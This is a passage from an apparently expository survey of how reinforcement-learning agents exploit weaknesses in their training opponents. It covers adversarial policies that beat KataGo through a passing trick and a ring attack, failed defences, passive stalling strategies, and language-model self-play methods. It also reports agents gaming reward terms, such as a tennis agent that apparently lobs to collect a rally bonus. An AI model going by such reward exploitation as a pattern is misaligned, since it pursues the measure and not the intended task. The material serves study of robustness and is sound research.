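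Since only the bombing rule had changed, most of the wins against SimpleAgent probably depended on bombs it should not have laid. The result does not show how many of those wins came from SimpleAgent killing itself. An opponent that doesn't waste its bombs is also more dangerous, and the learners had trained only against harmless opponents.

In the exploration paper, Gao and colleagues trained a team only against motionless opponents, again with a filter for suicidal moves. It won 69, 65 and 76 games in three sets of 100 against a SimpleAgent team, an average of 70%, and so did as well against SimpleAgent as the team that took second place. The two experiments used slightly different rewards, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that results against SimpleAgent are a poor measure of what the second stage of training taught. The filter clearly mattered, because without it the learners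 in the exploration paper did not win a single game against motionless opponents in 5,000 rounds of training.

### A weakness in a superhuman Go program

SimpleAgent is a modest program that follows fixed rules. The board game Go can be used to test whether stronger opponents also have such weaknesses. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play and is far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

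Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs called adversaries only to beat one frozen copy of KataGo. Each adversary started with a random network and played only against KataGo, beginning with early, weaker versions. It learned only from its own moves, since copying KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

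#### Passing too early

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which is still about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary beat KataGo because of how the game was scored. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules KataGo used, an empty area that borders both colours counts for neither player, even if one colour's stones there could not avoid capture. The adversary secured a small corner and left some stones in the territory KataGo was about to claim. KataGo passed without removing them, and the adversary then passed too, ending the game with more points.

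Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

#### The ring attack

Repeating the training against the patched KataGo produced a different attack. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a group of the adversary's own, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

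This adversary won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when it used 4,096 visits per move, a level well beyond the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but an unpatched version still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer. Training this adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, much more than finding the passing trick took.

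Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so the usual ranking of players becomes circular. KataGo beats the best professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and an amateur beats the adversary. KataGo would hardly ever build such a ring and lose it unless the adversary provoked the blunder, but provoking it takes very little of what people normally mean by skill at Go.

### How far the ring attack transfers

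Wang and colleagues also tested the ring adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win no games against such programs.

The attack strategy transferred much better than the program that discovered it. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the rings by hand. The expert then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat Leela Zero. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

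The expert even won after giving the KataGo bot a handicap of nine stones, an enormous head start. In ordinary play, KataGo gives the handicap. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received two stones and extra time in a match against KataGo this year to make the chances roughly equal. The KataGo versions differ, but the contrast shows how much a player can gain from knowing about a single weakness.

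### Repairs and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, it won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring attack.

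In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two more ambitious ones. In the first, KataGo and an adversary trained against each other for nine rounds. Each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, which then trained against the improved KataGo. For the second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo might misjudge large rings because its convolutional network works outward from neighbouring points.

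All the defended programs lost to new attackers. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plainer account of the same work, supplies the 27% figure below.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
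| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from taking a stone back. This saves a group of the adversary's stones that had been almost certain to be captured.

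In the arms race, KataGo learned to beat nearly every attacker it had met, but it still lost to new ones that built rings of a different size or put different stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say that people find these variations about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had adapted to particular attackers without learning how to defend against rings in general, much as the Pommerman agent had adapted to SimpleAgent without learning to fight.

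The repairs did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much computing power as the defended KataGo, but it rarely won when KataGo searched more deeply. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. However, finding those attacks takes a lot of computing power. The attacker's side of the arms race used 18 times as much as the defender's.

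The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. An experiment in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) complicates both conclusions. It trained two networks, one purely convolutional and one alternating convolutional and transformer layers, on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. Both then played 720 games against the original ring adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary's success rate was 70% against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

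So a network can have trouble with rings even if it never trained by self-play, perhaps because rings are also rare in human games. Its design also seems to matter. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. KataGo's first repair had also looked good against the old adversary, so the 24% may be weak evidence of how the mixed network would do against a new one.

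The weakness remained in 2025. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained networks on the project's website, says that Go networks in general are still unusually weak when very large groups are in danger, and that work on blind spots continued through that year. It also warns that one small network, posted in September 2025, "might be fragile" in unfamiliar situations because it appears to have been trained to win matches against superhuman opponents.

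### When is exploiting a weakness good play?

Each of these agents played well against the opponent it had trained on. Blocking SimpleAgent diagonally is correct play if the task is to beat it, and the ring adversary is an approximate best response to KataGo.

This defence is sound when the goal is to beat the training opponent. Wang and colleagues wanted a program that beat KataGo, and they got one. Gao and colleagues wanted to beat the other teams in a competition and used SimpleAgent as a stand-in for them, so a trick that worked only on SimpleAgent was of no use. Similarly, a language model that trains against one fixed opponent but will later deal with others does not benefit from tricks that work only on that opponent.

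An agent can learn a trick without losing its general ability. The expert who learned the ring attack could still play ordinary Go. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program that plays two small versions of poker. It wins much more from weak, hand-written opponents and remains competitive against equilibrium strategies. By contrast, the ring adversary loses to amateurs because its training rewarded it only for beating KataGo.

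Learning either a trick or a general skill would raise an agent's win rate against its training opponent, so results against ordinary players are better evidence of which it learned. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo can beat. They treat this as evidence of a narrow exploit, because a program that had become better at Go would beat the amateurs too. They also track how much computing power the adversary used, because otherwise beating KataGo with a stronger version trained for longer would count as finding a weakness.

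Removing the suspected weakness and leaving the opponent otherwise unchanged is even more informative. The rule against early passing hardly affected KataGo's strength, as the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search. Yet the passing adversary went from winning almost every game to winning none, so it evidently had no other way to win. CautiousAgent is a less clean test, because the new bombing rule removed a weakness but also made the opponent stronger.

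The corresponding test for the program under attack is to train a new attacker against it. In a digital card game studied in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points when each faced a learner trained specifically to beat it. The experiment trained only one attacker per defence, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that newly trained attackers eventually won more than half their games against every policy it tested, including those trained in a two-player setting to make them more robust.

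Beating several opponents is weaker evidence of skill if they learned in similar ways. The ring attack has worked against at least five superhuman Go programs, which were probably all trained much like KataGo. These wins show that the programs share a weakness. The adversary's losses to amateurs, who learned the game differently, are better evidence of how well it plays Go.

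## Why do some agents learn to wait for the other side to fail?

The agents that beat SimpleAgent and KataGo each had to find a particular way to make their opponent fail. If opponents often fail on their own, an agent can do well with a passive policy, which avoids risk and lets the opponent's mistakes decide the outcome.

### When waiting pays more than attacking

Suppose a game pays +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the opponent often blows itself up, as beginners do in Pommerman. If the agent waits, the opponent blows itself up in 60% of games and the rest are draws. If the agent attacks, it blows itself up in 40% of games. When it survives, it wins 90% of those games and draws the rest.

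waiting: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

attacking: 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.14

Waiting is worth about four times as much, so a learner should come to prefer it. The agent doesn't provoke the opponent's mistakes, but they don't cancel out of the update here. An agent that has already killed itself can't benefit from them, so even perfect credit assignment would reinforce waiting.

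Now suppose the opponent becomes more careful, while the odds of an attack stay the same. If the opponent destroys itself in a fraction p of games, waiting is worth p, so attacking becomes the better choice once p falls below 0.14. This can easily happen in self-play, because once the agent and its copy have both stopped laying bombs, neither blows itself up, so every game is a draw and waiting is worth 0.

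An agent that has almost stopped attacking may never find this out. Suppose it attacks in one game in 1,000. The average policy gradient towards attacking is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the probability of attacking, so it is about 250 times smaller than at 50%. Evidence also builds up slowly, because the agent needs about 190 attacks, or 190,000 games at this rate, before the average return of 0.14 is twice its standard error.

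Waiting also deprives the agent of practice at attacking. If it learned to survive its own attacks 90% of the time, attacking would be worth 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.71, which is more than waiting earns even against the original, careless opponent. But early in training, the agent can only compare waiting with its own unskilled attacks.

### A tennis agent that lobs

*Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (Mohan, 2025) describes an agent that seems to have learned to wait. The agent plays full matches of simulated tennis, choosing among ten kinds of shot. After each shot, the simulator randomly draws one of three outcomes: the agent wins the point, loses it, or the rally continues. The opponent's skill affects only the probabilities of these outcomes, and the opponent does not adapt.

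The finished agent won 98.2% of 500 matches against an evenly rated opponent. It returned about 94–95% of serves with a simple block, and 60–63% of its rally shots were defensive lobs. Mohan puts the figures for professional men at roughly 20–30% for blocked returns and 5–15% for lobs, and concludes that the agent's strategy is to survive until the opponent makes a mistake.

The style is cautious, but the simulator's published rules only partly support that explanation. The table gives the basic probabilities for the four rally shots, before adjustments for fatigue and other circumstances. The share of rallies won is for an agent that repeats the same shot until the point ends.

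| Rally shot | Wins the point | Loses it | Rally continues | Share of rallies won | How often the agent chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive lob | 6% | 5% | 89% | 55% | 60–63% |
| Neutral | 9% | 7% | 84% | 56% | 6–8% |
| Aggressive | 16% | 15% | 69% | 52% | 29–32% |
| Approach to the net | 14% | 13% | 73% | 52% | 0.3–1% |

The neutral shot wins slightly more rallies than the lob. Lobbing is a little less tiring, which may narrow the gap, but an agent trained only to win would have little reason to lob so often. After eight shots, the rules slightly reduce the agent's own chance of winning the point with each shot, and long rallies don't wear the opponent down. The rules don't distinguish points won by a good shot from points won by an opponent's error, so we can't tell from the results how many mistakes the agent waited for.

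However, the agent gets 0.05 each time a rally continues, as well as +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. An agent that only lobs keeps the rally going about eight times per point, which adds 0.40. With neutral shots, it would do so about five times, which would add 0.26. Including the result of the point, lobbing earns about 0.50 per point and the neutral shot about 0.39, even though the neutral shot wins more often. A bonus for winning long rallies also favours the lob.

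The bonus is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the lobbing. The calculation treats each point separately, while the algorithm gives less weight to later rewards, which favours shorter points. The bonus can't explain all of the caution, because an agent trained before Mohan added it already blocked 87% of returns. Mohan also blames a penalty for losing a point that is larger than the reward for winning one. That was true of an early version, in which the penalty was 5, but in the final version the reward is at least as large as the penalty.

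Caution also lost the agent few, if any, points in this simulator. By the basic probabilities, an agent that attacked with every shot would win about 65% of points on its own serve and 52% on the opponent's. The agent actually won 65.0% and 52.6%. At those rates, a player wins about 83% of its service games and 56% of the opponent's, which is enough to win nearly every match. The agent did attack when serving, where attacking worked slightly better, and hit a flat, wide serve 88–92% of the time.

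Another of Mohan's agents, a simpler learner, chose the lob for 75.5% of its shots and lost 99 of 100 matches. This may not be good evidence that lobbing alone doesn't win. All ten shots in the table of basic probabilities win points more often than they lose them, so even this agent should have won most of its matches. Mohan calls it an early baseline and rewrote the simulator during the project, so the two agents may not have played under the same rules.

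Researchers can check whether an agent depends on its opponents' mistakes by counting the different ways it wins. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) does this for simulated dogfights, separating wins by gunfire from wins in which the opponent flew too low. Against two opponents, a conservative shooter and an aggressive one, 51 of the agent's 1,453 wins (3.5%) came from the opponent flying too low. The agent may have forced some of these by chasing its opponent, but few wins can have come from waiting for the other aircraft to crash.

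### Making delay costly

The most direct way to discourage stalling is to penalize the agent for taking time. Mohan's earlier agents often reached the 750-step match limit because they kept rallying defensively. Mohan added a penalty for unfinished matches and made several other changes, and the final agent's matches averaged about 550 steps. It is unclear which change helped, because the paper also lists penalties for every step but its reward formula contains only the 0.05 bonus. The final agent finished its matches but still mostly lobbed.

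In *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI*, Halina and Guzdial (2022) found that three agents with hand-designed rewards needed a time penalty. The penalty was 1 point per step, compared with a reward of 1,000 for winning, and was meant to keep the agents from stalling or repeating the same actions. But they left it out of their main method because a player can also win a fighting game by running down the clock.

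*Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) provides a better test of what such penalties do. It describes three agents trained with different time penalties in the commercial fighting game *Blade & Soul*. A match lasts at most 180 seconds, and a win earns a reward of 10.

| Style | Penalty per 0.1 seconds | Average match | Wins against an agent without style rewards | Record against professionals |
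|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.008 | 66.6 s | 59.5% | 11–1 |
| Balanced | 0.004 | 91.7 s | 63.8% | 5–7 |
| Defensive | 0 | 179.9 s | 63.2% | 5–5 |

The defensive agent used almost all the available time in the average match. Besides the difference in time penalty, the aggressive agent had the largest penalty for keeping its distance, and the defensive agent's reward gave more weight to its own health than to damaging the opponent.

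The aggressive style did slightly worse than the other two against the other program but much better against professionals, though ten or twelve matches against professionals per style is a small sample. Oh and colleagues report that human players often need a break between exchanges, and the aggressive agent never gave them one. The defensive style therefore had a disadvantage that did not show up in matches between programs.

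### Changing what a draw is worth

In the wait-or-attack example, a draw carries no penalty, so waiting is safe. The table compares the effects of penalizing draws and of teaching the agent to attack more safely.

| Change to the example | Value of waiting | Value of attacking | Attacking is better if the opponent self-destructs in fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.14 | 14% of games |
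| A draw scores −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 41% |
| A draw scores −1 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 54% |
| The agent kills itself in only 10% of attacks | 0.60 | 0.71 | 71% |

Even if a draw scores −1, the same as a loss, waiting is still better against the original opponent. This penalty makes the agent switch to attacking sooner as opponents improve, but it also leaves an agent in a bad position with no reason to fight for a draw. Safer attacks help more in this example and don't change the aims of the game.

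After training, researchers can also adjust how an agent treats draws. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) did this with DeepNash, an agent that plays Stratego, a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces. Under the paper's rules, a game was a draw after 200 moves without an attack. DeepNash often moved a piece back and forth to threaten a weaker opposing piece, and it drew some games against people that it could have won.

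One of Perolat and colleagues' fixes was a setting called "eagerness". The network normally receives a number, r, that is 0 just after an attack and rises to 1 when the game becomes a draw. During matches, they replaced r with 1 − (1 − r)². After 100 moves without an attack, r is 0.5, but the network receives 0.75, as if 150 moves had passed. They also limited repeated threats. They don't report the effect of either change separately, but DeepNash won 42 of its 50 ranked matches against human experts.

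Agents do not always become passive when a draw carries no penalty. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online strategy game in which each player tries to capture the other's base. It earned +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 if the game reached 2,048 turns, with no extra reward for attacking. The agent became the strongest player on the public ladder and won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. Its training games lasted about 730 turns on average, well short of the limit. An earlier agent for the same game became too aggressive when trained without extra rewards.

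The rules of Generals.io probably explain much of the difference. Captured land produces new troops, so a player who sits still falls behind. A player whose attack fails loses troops, but not necessarily the game. Straka and colleagues also began training with the two bases only two to six steps apart. Even an untrained agent then captured the enemy base fairly often, so it could learn that attacking works.

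The choice of game matters for language models as well. *GameSmith* (2026) trains them by self-play on a large collection of generated games. It admits a game only if at least 25% of matches between two simple reference programs produce a winner. Between 3% and 15% of the models' training games were draws, and the rate did not rise above that range as the models improved. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, two competent players always draw, so they stop learning from the reward.

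### Rewarding attack and changing the opponents

A reward for attacking can also be too strong. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) trained simulated robot arms with three sets of rewards.

| Style | Scoring a goal | Conceding a goal | Committing a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Balanced | +2/3 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Defensive | 0 | −1 | −1/3 |

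With the aggressive weights, which count goals scored and conceded equally, an attack is worthwhile if it is more likely to lead to scoring a goal than to conceding one. With the balanced weights, scoring must be at least one and a half times as likely as conceding. Orsula preferred the balanced weights because the aggressive ones made the agent keep its mallet near the centre of the table and concede too many goals, especially against unfamiliar opponents.

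A robot commits a fault if the puck stays on its side for more than 15 seconds, and it loses a point after three faults, so the rule directly penalises stalling. An agent could also benefit from its opponent's faults, but Orsula gave no reward for them because they depend on the opponent's behaviour and it would be unclear how much credit the agent deserved.

Orsula then trained a new balanced agent against a pool that included eight saved versions of each style. The aggressive opponents forced it to defend, and the defensive ones were hard to score against. The experiments compare training with and without self-play, so they don't show how much the mixture of styles helped.

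Oh and colleagues measured this in *Blade & Soul*. They trained each style either against its own past versions or against a pool shared by all three styles. They then tested the agents against opponents that used the other two styles and had not been in the shared pool.

| Style | Win rate, own past versions only | Win rate, shared pool |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 64.7% | 64.8% |
| Balanced | 72.1% | 79.6% |
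| Defensive | 56.5% | 75.3% |

The aggressive agent gained almost nothing from the shared pool. Oh and colleagues suggest that it starts a fight whatever the opponent's style, so its training games are much the same in either pool. A defensive agent's games depend more on what its opponent does, and when it trains only against other defensive agents, it gets little practice against attacks. The shared pool made the defensive agent much better against other styles, but the experiment does not show whether it also became less passive.

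Waiting also stops earning reward if opponents stop making mistakes. DeepNash originally gave obvious blunders a tiny probability. Perolat and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this by avoiding captures and making harmless moves until DeepNash blundered. They therefore removed any move with a probability below 3%, both in the last stage of training and during matches. In self-play, this also means the learner no longer faces an opponent that rewards stalling.

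### When waiting is good play

Waiting is the right choice when it earns more reward than the best attack would against the opponents the agent will actually face. An agent that is well ahead often has more to lose than to gain by attacking. Orsula's final air hockey player switched to a defensive style when it had a large lead and to an aggressive one when it was behind.

An opponent's attack can also create an opening. One of Halina and Guzdial's agents earned extra reward for hitting an opponent who was in the middle of a move, and it won all ten of its matches against an agent that earned extra reward for any hit. Those ten matches may amount to only a few independent trials, since many other pairings split exactly 5–5, which could happen if the starting side decided the winner.

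A player in a lost position does well to get a draw. In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote chess programs and revised them after studying their games. Claude Opus 5 changed its program so that, when losing by 2.5 pawns or more, the program scored a draw as highly as a 1.2-pawn lead. In one game, the program used this rule to escape with a stalemate.

Claude Fable 5 had a different reason to play for draws. The experiment scored any game that reached 300 moves, counting both players' moves, as a loss. After one game ended this way, the model changed its program to value draws more as the limit approached. In a later game, the program's search found nothing better than a draw for a long stretch, so it held the position. Its opponent, the chess program Stockfish, then made a mistake on its 124th move, and Fable's program checkmated it 12 moves later.

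## Does self-play or a population of opponents remove the problem?

SimpleAgent made the same mistakes throughout training. In self-play, once the learner stops making a mistake, its opponent soon stops too, which removes the easiest rewards. But in a game such as chess, every win still depends on the other side's errors, and self-play has other weaknesses.

### What changes when the opponent is a copy

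A learner and its copy make the same errors on average. If they take turns going first, the errors cancel and the average result is 0. This is true whether they play perfectly or terribly, so a 50% win rate in self-play doesn't measure how well they play.

Copies also share blind spots. Suppose a risky shortcut gains 0.05 on average if the opponent doesn't know how to punish it and loses 1 if the opponent does. Self-play will reinforce the shortcut as long as the copy punishes it less than about one time in 21. The copy can discover the punishment only by trying it, which it may rarely do. KataGo still had trouble with large rings after its self-play training.

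A learner that always plays against its latest copy can also cycle through the same policies. In rock-paper-scissors, it would switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new policy wins every round against the one before, which looks like steady progress, but exploitability stays at 1.

More complicated games have such cycles too. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) trained small neural networks to play Exploding Kittens, a card game in which a player who draws the one exploding card without a Defuse card loses. Among the 20 strongest agents, 15% of all possible trios formed a cycle, compared with about 25% if every match had been a coin toss. Some of these cycles may be due to chance, since many agents were closely matched, but in 26 of the 190 pairs the lower-rated agent clearly won.

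### Settling for weak play

Early research on co-evolution, in which learners improve by competing with each other, found that both sides could stop improving while still weak. Researchers called this a mediocre stable state.

Backgammon was the main test case because self-play had famously succeeded there. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro trained a network by having it play against itself, and its successor, TD-Gammon, became one of the best players in the world. To test how much of this success was due to the learning algorithm, Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, replaced it with a much cruder one. A champion network with 3,980 weights played a few games against a slightly altered copy, and the copy became the new champion if it won more than half.

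The networks improved rapidly and then "sank into mediocrity". Pollack and Blair blamed luck. Two similar backgammon players may need hundreds of games to show which is better, so after only a few, a worse network could easily replace a good one. They made three changes:

- The players used the same dice rolls twice, swapping sides in between.
- A successful challenger moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way towards its own.
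- The challenger had to win three games out of four, later five out of six, and finally seven out of eight.

The last change helps because, although far fewer challengers succeed, a larger share of those that do are better than their opponents. In a rough calculation that treats games as independent, a challenger with a 45% chance of winning each game would win at least three out of four 24% of the time, while one with a 55% chance would do so 39% of the time. For at least seven out of eight, the figures are 1.8% and 6.3%.

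With these changes, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program, after 100,000 generations. When Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times with the same schedule, only one player was competitive, because the schedule raised the standard too early in most runs. When they raised it only after more than 15% of recent challengers had succeeded, all ten players were competitive.

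Pollack and Blair also compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. Against a weak opponent, learning was fast at first, then slowed as the learner began to win most games. Against a strong one, it was very slow at first and sped up as the win rate approached 50%. Self-play worked better than either, which they attribute to the opponent always staying at about the right level.

Tesauro (1998) replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* that his 1992 networks were substantially stronger when he tested them against Pubeval. The learning algorithm therefore seems to have mattered more than the original experiment suggested, but the experiment still shows that self-play with a very simple algorithm can make substantial progress in backgammon.

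Players can also get stuck for reasons other than luck. Blair and Pollack's *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?* describes several forms of what it calls collusion, although no agent intends it. Two players may draw every game, keep playing the same narrow style, or take turns giving each other easy wins. A narrow style can reinforce itself. If one player steers towards a kind of position it is good at, the other gets most of its practice there, becomes good at it too, and then has reason to steer towards it as well.

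An agent trained on its own rewards should eventually stop taking turns winning, because it would earn more by never losing on purpose. Repeated draws and narrow styles are harder to escape, because the agent hasn't practised the alternatives and may earn less when it first tries them.

Backgammon makes this problem less likely. It has no draws, dice rolls put players in unfamiliar positions, and almost any position can be reached from any other. Blair and Pollack suggest that these features, which chess and tic-tac-toe lack, explain much of the success of TD-Gammon, which learned by self-play.

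### SPIRAL: a language model plays itself

In some forms of language-model self-play, one copy of the model writes problems for another to solve. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead had a single model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, three-card Kuhn poker and a simple trading game. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and training lasted 400 steps with 128 samples per step.

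The games were meant to improve reasoning in general. After training on them, the base version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, improved its average score on eight mathematics, science and general-knowledge tests from 34.0% to 44.5%, although it had not trained on questions of that kind.

Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training against a random player led to collapse. Models trained against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite improved at first, but their reasoning scores then levelled off. The table compares the win rate of the model trained against Gemini with the self-play model's win rate against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier.

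| Training step | Trained against Gemini, win rate against Gemini | Self-play, win rate against its earlier copy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues take the first column to mean that the model exploited Gemini's fixed weaknesses and stopped learning anything more general. That may be right, but the win rate alone doesn't show it. Before training, the base model did worse than a random player against a related Gemini model at both tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, so much of the early rise from losing every game to winning most of them may have come from learning the rules and basic tactics. The levelling-off of the reasoning scores is better evidence for their interpretation, but it could also mean that further real progress at these games no longer helped with mathematics.

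The second column is even harder to interpret. If each copy beats the one 16 steps earlier about 51.6% of the time, the average of the three figures, and these small gains add up, the model at step 384 would beat the one from step 16 in about 82% of games. But if the model is cycling through strategies that beat one another, as in rock-paper-scissors, the same figures could occur without any overall progress.

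Tests against opponents from outside the training are more informative. After self-play on all three games, the model won an average of 59.5% of matches against Gemini-2.0-Flash across six games, three of which it had not trained on. The base model won 18.7%. But an instruction-tuned model without this self-play training won 57.6%, and on the three training games it did slightly better on average than the self-play model (49.1% against 47.1%). Some of the self-play model's improvement may therefore have come from following instructions and producing legal moves more reliably.

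#### A test on other games

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether training against a fixed opponent produces a narrow skill. They trained two versions of Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, one by self-play and one against a fixed expert program, then tested both on six games. The table gives normalized scores for moving first and second in every game except Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

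| Game | Trained by self-play | Trained against the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.3 / 32.1 | 88.0 / 42.0 |
| Connect Four | 30.7 / 14.9 | 20.4 / 5.7 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.2 / 3.4 | 63.2 / 28.8 |
| Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game | 58.4 / 27.7 | 47.4 / 35.6 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 |

The model trained against the expert became better at tic-tac-toe but worse at Connect Four, the most similar of the other games, and at Hanabi. It did better in both forms of poker when moving second, so the advantage of self-play isn't uniform.

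In the same experiment with Kuhn poker, the model trained against a fixed expert scored exactly zero on all five other games. Yuan and colleagues call this overfitting, but the uniform zeros suggest a more basic failure, perhaps that the model no longer produced usable moves in unfamiliar games. The model was probably not exploiting its opponent's errors, since an expert at such a small game makes few. As with Spencer's game, training against a single strong opponent can be too narrow.

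### A separate baseline for each role

In self-play, the two players' rewards always add up to zero, so a baseline that averages rewards over both players stays at 0, even when one role has an advantage. In Exploding Kittens, the first player wins 63.4% of games between Ananda Kumar's agents, so its expected reward is about +0.27 and the second player's is about −0.27. With a baseline of 0, training would on average reinforce whatever the model does when it goes first and discourage whatever it does when it goes second.

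SPIRAL keeps a separate running average for each game and role, a method that Liu and colleagues call role-conditioned advantage estimation. After each game, it updates the average for each player's role and subtracts it from that player's reward:

b ← 0.95 · b + 0.05 · R

advantage = R − b

In the Exploding Kittens example, a win would have an advantage of about 0.73 for the first player and 1.27 for the second, so winning from the harder side earns more credit. A loss would have an advantage of about −1.27 for the first player and −0.73 for the second. The average is somewhat noisy because about two thirds of its weight comes from the last 20 games. With an even chance of winning or losing, it is typically off by about 0.16.

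Without these baselines, the written reasoning of SPIRAL's models shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until a model might output only the word "bet". The mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. With the baselines, responses stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to noisier updates, which would explain unstable training but not why the reasoning specifically disappeared. A shared baseline doesn't always have such drastic effects. When Yuan and colleagues removed the separate baselines from their method, most scores fell but the models did not collapse. The poker model's scores on Leduc Hold'em dropped from 63.9 and 62.1 to 35.7 and 21.5. The Hanabi model lost only a few points on Hanabi, where both players earn similar rewards. The two methods differ in many other ways, so it is unclear why Yuan and colleagues' models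 did not collapse.

#### What it cannot correct

A role baseline subtracts the expected reward for a role, but it can't correct for a mistake in a particular game. If the first player wins despite a bad move, that move gets the same advantage of 0.73 as the player's other moves. If the roles are equally strong, both baselines are 0 and the method changes nothing on average.

Ananda Kumar's experiments used two training methods that assign credit differently. The group-based method gives every move in a game the same advantage. PPO uses a baseline that depends on the position, so it can discourage a bad move in a game the agent won. All 20 finalists nevertheless came from runs that used the group-based method. The methods also differed in how often they updated the network, so this isn't a clean test of credit assignment, but it does show that finer credit doesn't guarantee a stronger player.

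#### When every game ends the same way

Separate baselines can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. If the first player always wins, its baseline rises to +1 and the second player's falls to −1. Both advantages are then 0, even if both sides play badly.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, found something close to the mediocre stable state in a negotiation game. During self-play, the model's games grew longer and its training reward rose, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell. Nearly all the self-play games had begun to end the same way.

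Their remedy, called DEPT, keeps a fast and a slow running average of each role's reward. If the two averages are close and almost all games have the same outcome, DEPT treats training as stuck and changes the baseline. It then compares the common outcome with the role's highest average so far, and rare outcomes with the lowest.

Suppose the first player wins 95% of games, and its running average has ranged from −0.2 to +0.9. By DEPT's formula, the advantages become roughly:

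| Role | Win, ordinary baseline | Loss, ordinary baseline | Win, DEPT | Loss, DEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
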